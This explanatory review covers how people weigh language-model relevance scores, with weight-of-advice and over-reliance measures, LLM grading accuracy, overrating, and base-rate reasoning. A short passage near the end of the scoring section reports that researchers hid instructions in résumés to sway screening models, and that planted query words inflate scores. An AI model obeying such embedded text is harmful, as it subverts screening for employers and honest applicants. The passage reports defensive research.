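# How people use model-generated relevance scores when making their own choices

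## Relevance scores and the people who read them

A relevance score is a number or grade that rates how well an item fits a stated need, such as a search query, a job description or the inclusion criteria of a literature review. Large language models can score almost any text this way, and people can look at the scores before choosing.

In an invented example, a researcher is screening 3,000 abstracts for a review of trials on sleep and memory in older adults. A language model has scored each abstract from 0 to 100 against her inclusion criteria, and she sees the score beside the abstract. One abstract describes a trial whose participants were mostly middle-aged. She would give it about 40, but the model's score is 80. She rereads the abstract, settles on 60, and keeps the paper for full reading.

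The 80 evidently had some effect on her. She may have used it as a reference point, starting from it or comparing with it while still forming her own judgement. People often describe using scores this way, which leaves the decision with them. Scores may instead tend to replace judgement, and she might have adopted the 80 on a busier afternoon. Or the number may have raised her answer without her choosing to give it any weight, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A single 60 is consistent with all three accounts, so telling them apart requires carefully chosen terms and measures.

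### What a score expresses

A relevance score means little without the criteria behind it, because relevance depends on somebody's need. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, counts a document as relevant if it contains information that helps to satisfy the need described in the topic. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, point out that being on topic may not be enough. A web page about curing cancer with lemons is on topic for someone who asks whether lemons cure cancer, but its content is unlikely to be true, so an assessor who cares about correct answers could reasonably mark it as not relevant.

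A binary score sorts items into relevant and not relevant, while a graded score has more than two levels. Two reviewers who agree on every grade can still disagree about what to include, because they may draw the line between relevant and not relevant in different places. In one TREC passage-ranking task from 2021, human assessors graded 10,828 passages as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or irrelevant. Faggioli and colleagues mention two conventions for reducing these four grades to two. Counting only the top two grades as relevant gives 3,427 relevant passages, about 32 per cent, while counting everything except "irrelevant" gives 6,490, or 60 per cent.

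A ranking lists items in order of their scores, and a cut-off is the score or rank below which nobody examines the items. A recommendation names an action, such as including a paper or interviewing a candidate. Many systems also supply a rationale, the model's written reasons for its score. The difference between a score and a recommendation matters for experiments because a person can move their own rating part of the way towards a score of 80, but can only accept or reject a recommendation to include a paper.

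### Who judges, the person or the model

Faggioli and colleagues describe a spectrum of four levels at which people and language models can share relevance judgements. At the first level, people do all the judging, with at most some help from the interface, such as highlighted words or similar documents placed side by side. At the second, "AI assistance", a model might summarise a document, and a person then judges the summary. At the third, "human verification", a person accepts or rejects a model's judgement and rationale, or picks the better of two models' judgements. At the fourth, the model judges without any human check.

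The researcher with her abstracts is at the level of human verification, where a score can affect a person's choice. In manual work there is no model score, and in full automation nobody reads the score before it is used. She can easily slip into full automation without noticing, though. If she opens only the abstracts that score above 50, she verifies those and leaves the rest to full automation.

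Faggioli and colleagues thought that people who verify a model's labels might catch its mistakes, and that the labels and explanations might help non-expert assessors but could also bias them. Experiments have to separate how often models make scoring mistakes from how people use the scores.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Researchers usually study how people use relevance scores with the judge–advisor system, which psychologists were using to study advice before language models existed. A person makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement.

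*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes a typical trial. In the first experiment, 27 students each completed 60 trials. In each one, they estimated the distance between two European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an estimate supposedly from a skilled earlier participant and gave a second estimate and confidence rating. A program had actually generated the advice by raising or lowering the student's first estimate by between 5 and 75 per cent, which let the researchers control exactly how far the advice lay from the student's opinion.

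Researchers have used nearly the same procedure with AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and predicted again. They rated their confidence at each step. Neither experiment concerned relevance. In a relevance version, our reviewer would give her own 0-to-100 score before seeing the model's.

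Researchers can instead show the score from the start. They randomly assign people to judge the abstracts with or without scores and compare the results, or they show different groups different scores for the same abstract. This is closer to using a screening tool that displays the score beside the text. It also allows for anchoring, which the three-stage procedure partly prevents because someone who has already written down 40 has her own value to hold on to. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which models how people combine AI output with their own judgement, applies its anchoring parameter only where the person sees the AI's recommendation before judging.

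The three-stage procedure gives researchers each person's judgement of every item before and after seeing the score, but asking for the first judgement changes the situation and may make people more attached to that judgement. The group design avoids this problem, but researchers can only estimate from the other group what a given person would have answered without the score.

### Weight of advice

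The standard measure for the three-stage procedure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

The reviewer began at 40, saw a score of 80 and ended at 60, so the calculation is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. She gave the score and her own view equal weight. The result would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted the 80. A value below 0 means that she moved away from the score, and a value above 1 means that she overshot it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe such cases as rare, perhaps under 5 per cent. Some researchers use the absolute values of both differences, which would also give 0.5 for a move from 40 down to 20, so it helps to check which version a study uses.

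The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) asked students to estimate annual rainfall with the help of a simulated advisor, and had to drop four trials (0.07 per cent) for this reason. Exact matches were rare because the scale ran from 1 to 5,000. On a four-grade relevance scale, a person and a model will often pick the same grade, and every such trial has to be dropped.

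The formula also causes trouble when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the reviewer starts at 78 and sees 80, a one-point adjustment counts as a weight of 0.5, the same as her 20-point move. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that such ratio formulas pose several measurement problems, and they propose estimating the weights by regression across many judgements. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, takes a similar approach. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to one source and 0.28 to the other. These pooled estimates give more influence to rounds with a large gap between first forecast and advice, so they can differ from a simple average of individual weights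 of advice.

A person who gives advice a weight of 0 may still have used it. In the capital-cities experiment, when the advice was closest to the students' first estimates, they kept those estimates in about 80 per cent of cases, but their confidence rose, so they had used the advice as confirmation.

The more serious limitation is that the weight does not show whether the move improved accuracy. Suppose a panel of experts would give the reviewer's abstract a 65. Her move from 40 to 60 then cut her error from 25 points to 5. If the panel would give it a 35, the same move raised her error from 5 points to 25. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found something similar on a Norwegian television game show, where contestants estimated quantities for money and took advice from family, celebrities or viewers in their home town. The average weight was 0.58, which is high for human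 advice, but the estimates hardly improved.

There is also no single correct weight to give advice. Schultze and Chen designed their rainfall task so that they could calculate the best weight. It is 50 per cent when both sides have equally good information, about 67 per cent when the advice is based on twice as many measurements, and zero when it is based on none. Whether 50 per cent is too much weight for a language model's relevance score depends on how accurate that model is compared with that reader on that kind of text.

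### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To tell whether people follow a score wisely, researchers have to compare their choices with the correct answer. People over-rely on a model when they follow it where it is wrong and they would have been right, and under-rely when they reject it where it is right and they are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that appropriate reliance requires avoiding both. A person could avoid under-reliance by accepting every score, or over-reliance by rejecting every score, without judging any of them.

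When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) list these outcomes in *Under what influence* as part of a larger scheme. Their labels differ somewhat from the ones here. For example, they call the third row of this table "detrimental self-reliance".

| First judgement | Model | Final judgement | Outcome |
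|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct override |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance |

An override is a final decision that goes against the model's score or recommendation, and as the table shows, it can be good or bad.

Many studies have instead counted how often the final decision matches the model's, which measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. Suppose two reviewers each screen 100 abstracts and end up agreeing with the model on 85. The first agreed on those 85 before she saw any scores and changed nothing. The second initially agreed on 45 and switched on 40 more after seeing the scores. Their agreement rates are identical, even though the scores changed only the second reviewer's decisions. Campagner and colleagues make this objection to agreement measures, and their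 data support it. Across four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians, final agreement with the AI reached 81 per cent, but their index of how far agreement had risen since the first decision never exceeded 0.27.

Counting switches is better, but a switch can be for the worse. Suppose that in the second reviewer's 55 initial disagreements, the model was right on 35 and wrong on 20. She switched on 30 of the 35 and on 10 of the 20, so she under-relied in 5 of 35 cases (14 per cent) and over-relied in 10 of 20 (50 per cent). Overall, her correct answers rose from 20 of the 55 to 40. A researcher who reported only her 40 switches would miss both this gain and the ten errors she adopted from the model.

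Researchers have not settled on a single measure of over-reliance. In *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026) calculated the existing measures on the same synthetic dataset to make them comparable. Percentages from different studies may have different denominators. Much of the earlier work on AI advice also used models that predict a single label, not language models that write out their reasons.

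### What "reference point" and "replacement" predict

Put two reviewers in the three-stage experiment. One starts at 40, the other at 70, and both see a score of 80.

If scores replace judgement, both people finish at 80, with a weight of advice of 1, and their first judgements no longer help to predict their final ones. If the score is 60 instead, both finish at 60. In the group design, a score 20 points higher likewise raises the group's average by 20. In a yes-or-no task, everyone who disagreed with the model switches to its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so they never under-rely on the model but over-rely on it every time it is wrong.

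If the score is a reference point, each final judgement depends on both the score and the reviewer's own estimate. With a weight of 0.5, the reviewers finish at 60 and 75, closer together than they began. Lowering the score from 80 to 60 shifts each final judgement by 10 points, and in the group design the average moves, but by less than 20 points.

Averages can hide differences in how people use a score. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, treat advice taking as two stages. People first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it fully or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how much weight to give it. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromised, or from one in which half the people copied the score and half ignored it, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution of weights.

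Even the distribution does not show how a reviewer reached a particular decision. A reviewer who compares her score of 40 with the model's 80, rereads the abstract and concludes that the model is right has a weight of 1, but she has still made the decision herself. Moving only partway toward the model's score does not prove that a reviewer deliberated, either. Schultze and Chen list as a robust finding that people fail to ignore advice they know to be useless.

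Wrong scores are a sharper test of whether people still make the decision themselves. If they do, their own reading of the abstract should lead them to follow wrong scores less often than right ones, wherever the text gives them grounds to notice the error. If the score replaced their judgement, the two rates would be equal. The reviewer with 55 disagreements followed the model in 86 per cent of the cases where it was right and 50 per cent of those where it was wrong, so she was using some judgement of her own. But she also adopted half of the errors she could have avoided, so a person can treat the score as a reference point and still over-rely on it.

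## How a language model produces a relevance score and how accurate it is

How often scores are wrong depends on the model and on how the scoring is set up. Most of that setup is in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the item to be scored.

### From a prompt to a grade

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, describe an open-source tool that reproduces a grading method from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A program inserts a search query and a passage of text into a fixed prompt, which defines four grades roughly as follows:

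- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 3: it deals only with the query and contains the exact answer

The prompt also splits the task into steps. The model must consider what the searcher probably wanted, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and weigh these to reach a whole number. As instructed, it returns only the number, with no written reasoning. The tool's makers used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, but *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reran the same prompt on other large models and on smaller open-source ones.

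The prompt has no graded examples for the model to imitate, so the scores depend heavily on how the grades are worded. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used the tool at TREC 2024 with a looser definition of grade 3. The original wording required the exact answer, but under the new wording a passage could get a 3 for a partial or complete answer.

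To score abstracts this way, the reviewer from the sleep-and-memory example would replace the query with her inclusion criteria and the passage with an abstract, and could ask for a score from 0 to 100. The procedure does not ensure that a score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance that the paper belongs in her review.

Some tools report decimals even though the model picks whole grades. A model assigns a probability to every possible grade before it outputs one, and Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, use these probabilities to calculate an average grade. If the probabilities of grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is

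0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

which becomes 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can also run the prompt several times and average the results. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, did this with slightly different wordings each time. A proposal that gets a 4 four times and a 5 once ends up with 4.2.

### Agreement with human assessors

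In the original UMBRELA tests, Upadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade passages from five years of TREC and compared its grades with those of human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

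A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With four grades, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on the year. It rose to between 0.42 and 0.50 when the researchers merged the grades into relevant and not relevant. GPT-4o gave a 0 to about 75 per cent of the passages that people had graded 0, but it matched the human grade for only about 50 per cent of the passages graded 1, 30 per cent of those graded 2 and 45 per cent of those graded 3.

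The same grades worked much better for comparing search systems. The researchers ranked the systems that had entered TREC once with human grades and once with GPT-4o's, and the two rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94 (Kendall's tau). A system's result is an average over many passages and queries, so individual errors can largely cancel out. That doesn't happen when a reviewer uses one score to decide about one abstract, so these high correlations are little evidence that her score is accurate.

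When a model and a human assessor disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues sided with GPT-4o. People also disagree with each other about relevance. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that most of the more capable ones agreed with NIST assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. Those studies used other queries and documents, so the comparison is only approximate.

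### One at a time, in pairs or in lists

UMBRELA grades each passage in a separate prompt. A model can also compare two items, rank a list, or score a whole batch at once.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six formats for judging how well résumés fit a job. For each of 14 jobs, they generated an artificial résumé that met every stated requirement. They then made variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés in all and a known order of strength within each job. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the résumés.

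When the models judged résumés one at a time, scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes more reliably than grades from 1 to 5 or yes-or-no decisions. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model still shortlisted that résumé every time.

Comparing résumés introduced a different error. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the models were most likely to pick the strongest résumé when it came last.

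Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found a similar problem with search passages. They gave four small open-weight models pairs of passages that human assessors had put in different classes of relevance, and presented each pair in both orders. The model changed its preference when the order changed in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When it kept the same preference, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Pairwise judgements can therefore be quite accurate if somebody runs each pair twice and discards the contradictions, but this gets expensive. The reviewer's 3,000 abstracts make about 4.5 million pairs, so she would need about 9 million comparisons.

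Batch scoring is a cheaper compromise, in which several items share one prompt and each gets its own score. But an item's score then depends partly on its position and on the other items in the prompt. Frohmann and colleagues split the score of an item into two parts:

score in a given order = average score over all orders + shift due to this order

Researchers repeatedly shuffled the same search results and recorded which passages scored above a cut-off. Five models trained for scoring ranked passages almost equally well, with results within 0.010 of each other on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten items are ordered. After a shuffle, though, the sets of passages they retained overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean identical sets. nDCG@10 does not capture this difference because it depends only on the order of the top ten, while whether a passage passes the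 cut-off depends on the size of its score.

If the reviewer's software scores abstracts in batches, an abstract near her cut-off could stay or go depending on the order in which she uploaded the files. Averaging scores over several shuffles reduces this effect but takes several times as much computation. Frohmann and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for giving the same item different scores in different orders, which made the retained sets more stable, though still not identical. Scoring each abstract in its own prompt removes the dependence on order.

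### Overrating

Models that grade relevance tend to grade too high. Yu and colleagues ran versions of the UMBRELA prompt on passages from TREC 2019 and 2020. On the four-grade scale, their models graded 45 to 67 per cent of passages higher than the human assessor did, and 5 to 12 per cent lower. The errors were mostly mild, and irrelevant passages rarely got a 3 but often got a 1 or a 2. With only two grades to choose from, the models overrated 19 to 45 per cent of passages and underrated 2 to 11 per cent.

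The models' probabilities did not help identify the errors. In the yes-or-no version, each model assigned an average probability above 95 per cent to its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A reviewer who checked only the uncertain scores would miss most of the inflated ones.

Yu and colleagues' models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but larger models also overrate relevance. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors who did not see its labels. Of an average of 332 passages per query, the assessors placed 84 in the top two grades and GPT-4o placed 110. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o made looser inferences. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a text about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor marked as not relevant. No second assessor graded the same queries, so it is hard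 to say how much of the gap goes beyond the usual difference between a strict and a lenient assessor.

Overrating varies greatly with the model and the prompt. Alaofi and colleagues tested models on passages, 33 per cent of which people had judged relevant. Given the same short prompt, Command-R+ labelled 84 per cent of the passages relevant and GPT-4o labelled 32 per cent. GPT-4 labelled 53 per cent relevant with the short prompt and 31 per cent with a prompt that asked for an explanation first. With the short prompt, human assessors agreed with 69 per cent of GPT-4o's "relevant" labels and 39 per cent of Command-R+'s. They agreed more often with the "not relevant" labels, at 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 98 per cent for Command-R+.

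These models are from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones still have the problem. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a different kind of relevance. The models were given a request and a fact about the user, such as a preference or an occupation, and judged whether the fact should affect the answer. Three people judged the same 3,969 pairs. Each marked about 20 per cent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. A small model that was not one of the five marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could mention creative processes.

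Average kappa was 0.300 between a model and a person, 0.426 between two people and 0.597 between two models. The figure for two people is probably somewhat high, since the researchers chose these three annotators partly because they had agreed reasonably well in a pilot round. The annotators were also judging facts about strangers, who might have had their own views on what was relevant. Still, the gap in how many facts people and models marked is large, and it responds to training. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the human judgements, the share of its "relevant" labels that matched the human majority rose from 27 to 61 per cent.

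### Planted query words

Word matching can inflate scores. Alaofi and colleagues noticed that when models labelled an irrelevant passage as relevant, it often contained the query's words. To test whether the words alone were enough, they made a passage for each of 53 queries by inserting the query at a random point among 100 random words. These passages were nonsense and should all have scored 0, but GPT-4 with the short prompt gave about 26 per cent of them the top grade. It made fewer such errors with longer prompts, and GPT-4o made few.

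Real but irrelevant passages were harder for most models. When the researchers planted query words in them, GPT-4 scored more of these passages above 0 than it had the nonsense ones, though it usually gave them only a 1. This case is closer to a reviewer's work, because the irrelevant abstracts she screens are readable and often come from her own field.

Yu and colleagues tested how much models' relevance scores depend on a query's words rather than its meaning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they added one of three sentences to the start of irrelevant passages. The first repeated the query, and the second mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words in a text. The third answered the question without using either word, by saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives. When the query was repeated, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade,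 while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant to this. Passages with the real answer mostly got a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. So matching words can raise an irrelevant text's score, and a relevant text can score too low if it uses different words. For example, an abstract that says "elderly" and "recall" might lose points if the criteria say "older adults" and "memory".

People who know that a model will read their text can exploit its weaknesses. Roy and colleagues hid instructions to the model inside résumés. A prompt that clearly separated the candidate's text from the screening rules cut the success rate of these attacks from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent.

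### The same number from different models

Roy and colleagues also checked whether a score of 65 means the same thing from different models. Each of their four models had given every résumé a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, a decision to shortlist or reject. For each model, the researchers looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced its decisions. They measured the fit with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of shortlisted résumés and the percentage of rejected résumés that the cut-off classifies correctly.

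| Model | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

A score of 65 therefore falls in the shortlist range for MiniMax and Nemotron but in the reject range for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A company that changed models and kept a cut-off of 60 would unintentionally change its standard. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, even the best cut-off doesn't cleanly separate shortlist decisions from rejections, so their scores and decisions are partly inconsistent.

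Roy and colleagues call this poor calibration, but their test included no human decisions or data on how anyone hired later performed. It shows that the models use the scale differently, but not which of them, if any, sets the cutoff correctly. Answering that requires a sample of items with known answers. The reviewer could judge a few hundred abstracts herself, without seeing the scores, and count how many in each score range she would include. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study like this for each type of job.

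### Scores as an order

A reader can avoid some of these problems by using scores only to rank items. Thelwall and colleagues argue for this using data from 2,267 applications for UK research grants. The task was to judge the quality of a proposal against the funders' criteria, which is not quite the same as judging relevance, but the problem with the scale is similar. In one engineering call, human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Scores from the best-performing model, Gemma 3 27B, were higher and much closer together, averaging 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29.

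A difference of half a point therefore means much more in a model's score than in a reviewer's. A model score of 4.99 is one standard deviation above the model's average, which corresponds to 5.19 on the reviewers' scale. Anyone who read the 4.99 as a reviewer's score would underestimate how well the proposal scored relative to the others. Converting scores to ranks removes both distortions, because adding a constant to every score or compressing their range does not change their order.

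The scores still have to put proposals in the right order, and Gemma's did so only modestly better than chance. Thelwall and colleagues used Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over ten runs per proposal, Gemma's scores had a rho of 0.26 with the mean reviewer score. With individual reviewers, the figure was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between two reviewers. The individual figure is the fairer comparison with a human reviewer, because a mean of several reviewers is less noisy than one reviewer's score. Someone who used Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

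Gemma was given only two sections of each application, so it might do better with the full text. The reviewers' average is also an imperfect standard. Even in a good ranking, the top proposal from a weak pool may not deserve funding, and the reviewer can't tell from the ranks where she can safely stop reading. When scores are close together, proposals twenty places apart may differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

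### What a high score should do to belief

How much a high score should change someone's mind depends on how common relevant items are and on how often irrelevant ones also score high. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reviewer's abstracts are relevant, and that the model gives a high score to 90 per cent of the relevant ones and 20 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Out of 2,000 abstracts, 100 are relevant and 90 of these score high. Of the 1,900 irrelevant abstracts, 380 also score high. The chance that a high-scoring abstract is relevant is

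90 / (90 + 380) = 19 per cent

A high score raises the chance that an abstract is relevant almost fourfold, to 19 per cent, but about four out of five high-scoring abstracts are still irrelevant. The 19 per cent is easy to confuse with the 90 per cent chance that a relevant abstract scores high.

If only 5 per cent of irrelevant abstracts scored high, 95 would do so instead of 380, and an abstract with a high score would have a 49 per cent chance of being relevant. The model finds the same number of relevant papers in both cases. Overrating is a problem because each additional irrelevant abstract with a high score makes a high score a weaker sign of relevance.

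The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of relevance before the reviewer sees the score are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A high score is 90 / 20 = 4.5 times as likely for a relevant abstract as for an irrelevant one, so the odds become 4.5 to 19, which is again 19 per cent. The same factor applies to any starting odds, so if half the abstracts in a pool were relevant, a high score would mean an 82 per cent chance of relevance. A reviewer who learned to trust high scores on a well-filtered collection could easily trust them too much on a broad one.

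A low score is much stronger evidence in this example. Ten relevant and 1,520 irrelevant abstracts score low, so a low score reduces the chance that an abstract is relevant from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But anyone who reads only the abstracts above the cut-off will miss the ten relevant ones below it.

Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 found 82 per cent of the facts that most annotators considered relevant, but only 33 per cent of the facts it marked as relevant met that standard.

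A second model's score may add less information than it seems to. If the second model had the same error rates as the reviewer's but unrelated errors, both models would give high scores to 81 of the 100 relevant abstracts and 76 of the 1,900 irrelevant ones, so an abstract that both scored high would have a 52 per cent chance of being relevant. If the two models made exactly the same errors, the chance would stay at 19 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' models agreed with each other far more than with people, which suggests that they shared many of their errors. A second high score from a similar model should therefore probably raise the reviewer's estimate to somewhere between 19 and 52 per cent.

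## How far a displayed score moves a person's judgement

A reader can calculate how much a high score should change her mind, but researchers have to study people to learn how much it does. Some have asked people how they use an AI's output, and others have measured how people's choices change when the output changes. The results of the two methods don't match well.

### What people say they do

Many people's accounts of how they use a score resemble the idea of a reference point. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. An AI classifier, which picked from a fixed set of answers, recommended an answer to each item and displayed its confidence. None of the tasks involved relevance. The researchers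 selected items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it every time would bring little benefit.

Some participants said they started from the AI's answer, some that they made up their own minds and then checked against it, and some that they mostly ignored it. Over 70 per cent said they had taken it partly into account. That is compatible with almost any amount of influence, since people with weights of advice of 0.05 and 0.95 have both taken the advice partly into account. Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation, correct or not, when it came with an explanation.

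*From Toil to Thought* (Ye, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study and much closer to the work of the reviewer with her 3,000 abstracts. It describes Arc, a literature-review tool in which a real language model suggests relevance tags for papers, with reasons, and the researcher has to verify each suggestion. Before building Arc, the team interviewed 20 experienced computing researchers, who wanted help with laborious filtering but did not want to hand over their judgement. One insisted that understanding a paper is something "you have to do yourself", whatever the tool. The team then compared Arc with a conventional workflow and concluded that it supports judgements researchers can verify. The comparison had only eight participants, far too few to estimate how often a suggested tag changes a decision.

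The main difficulty with people's own accounts of how a score influenced them is that they can't report what they would have decided without it, and larger samples don't solve this. A reviewer who moved from 40 to 60 after seeing an 80 can honestly report that she reread the abstract and formed her own view, but she can't know whether she would have stayed at 40 or reached 55 if she had reread it without seeing the 80. To measure the score's effect, researchers have to vary the score people see and compare their judgements.

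### Predicted ratings and taste

Researchers first studied how displayed scores affect people's judgement using recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or product. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users to re-rate films. Users gave much the same rating as before when the system displayed no prediction, but their ratings shifted towards the prediction when it displayed one, according to a summary in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems*, a set of slides on later work.

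In earlier work, users rated films from memory, so a prediction might have helped them reconstruct a faded opinion. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) was a tougher test because it asked for people's opinions at the time of consumption. In two of its three laboratory experiments, participants rated television programmes they had just watched. Predicted ratings still shifted their own, even though they should already have known whether they enjoyed the programme.

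These systems were not language models, and they dealt with taste, which has no correct answer beyond the person's own. A relevance judgement can be more or less accurate, so a reader has a better reason to consider someone else's score. But relevance judgements also change for reasons that have little to do with the item. Shokouhi and colleagues found in 2015 that the documents assessors had already seen affected how they judged later ones. The reviewer's unaided 40 may therefore partly reflect the abstracts she read just before.

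### Labels suggested by a language model

In one of the more informative experiments with real language models, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) asked annotators to decide which themes applied to a quotation from a community discussion. The task resembles judging relevance, since an annotator decides whether a text fits a stated description, but the model suggested a list of labels instead of giving a graded score.

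The main set of 200 quotations came from conversations held in New York in 2022 about community resources and COVID-19 vaccination. The list of themes had 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal", "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Basing decisions on data". Annotators recruited online each worked under one of four conditions:

- no suggestions
- a list of suggested tags below the quotation
- the same list, described as coming from AI
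- the suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options

GPT-4 produced the suggestions. The researchers also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. In addition, they ran the no-suggestion and plain-list conditions on 200 quotations from a Boston project with its own set of 41 labels. Five people annotated every quotation in each condition, and a label counted as the crowd's decision if at least three chose it.

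Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in their published abstract and 410 in another version of the paper. The study had seven combinations of dataset, model and condition, each with 200 quotations and five annotations per quotation. That makes 7,000 annotations, which would require 350 people at 20 quotations each. But the researchers had to reassign some tasks, and some annotators completed fewer than 20 quotations, so they would have needed more people to finish the work. Probably 350 was the planned number and 410 the number who took part. The results are the same in either case.

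Without suggestions, the crowd independently chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how they appeared. Suppose that the crowd kept all the suggested labels it would have chosen anyway. It then also adopted between 68 and 78 per cent of the suggestions it would otherwise have rejected. Requiring more annotators to agree gives lower percentages but the same pattern:

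| Annotators who had to choose the label | GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | GPT-4's labels chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

These figures describe groups, and a majority vote can magnify a modest change in individuals. If each of five annotators independently had a 45 per cent chance of choosing a label, at least three would choose it 41 per cent of the time. If suggestions raised each person's chance by 25 points, to 70 per cent, the majority would choose it 84 per cent of the time, a rise of 43 points. So the jump from 40 to over 80 per cent does not mean that the typical annotator copied twice as many labels.

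The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the data. Without them, the crowd applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest label for people's own reasons to get vaccinated. With the plain list of suggestions, the crowd applied it to 19, making it the joint second most common. An analyst might conclude from the first set of labels that hardly anyone in these communities cared about data, and from the second set that quite a lot of people did.

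It is less clear which conclusion would be right. The unassisted annotators were not experts, and an earlier exercise found only low or medium agreement between people on these labels. GPT-4 might have identified mentions of data that the annotators overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues show that the suggestions changed the labels, but their experiment has no independent standard for judging whether the labels got better or worse.

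#### Speed and confidence

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make annotators faster, but they found no sign of this. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions, 78 with the plain list, 79 when the list was attributed to AI and 66 when the labels were already highlighted. Part of the increase may come from an extra question in the assisted conditions about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. On the Boston quotations, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds.

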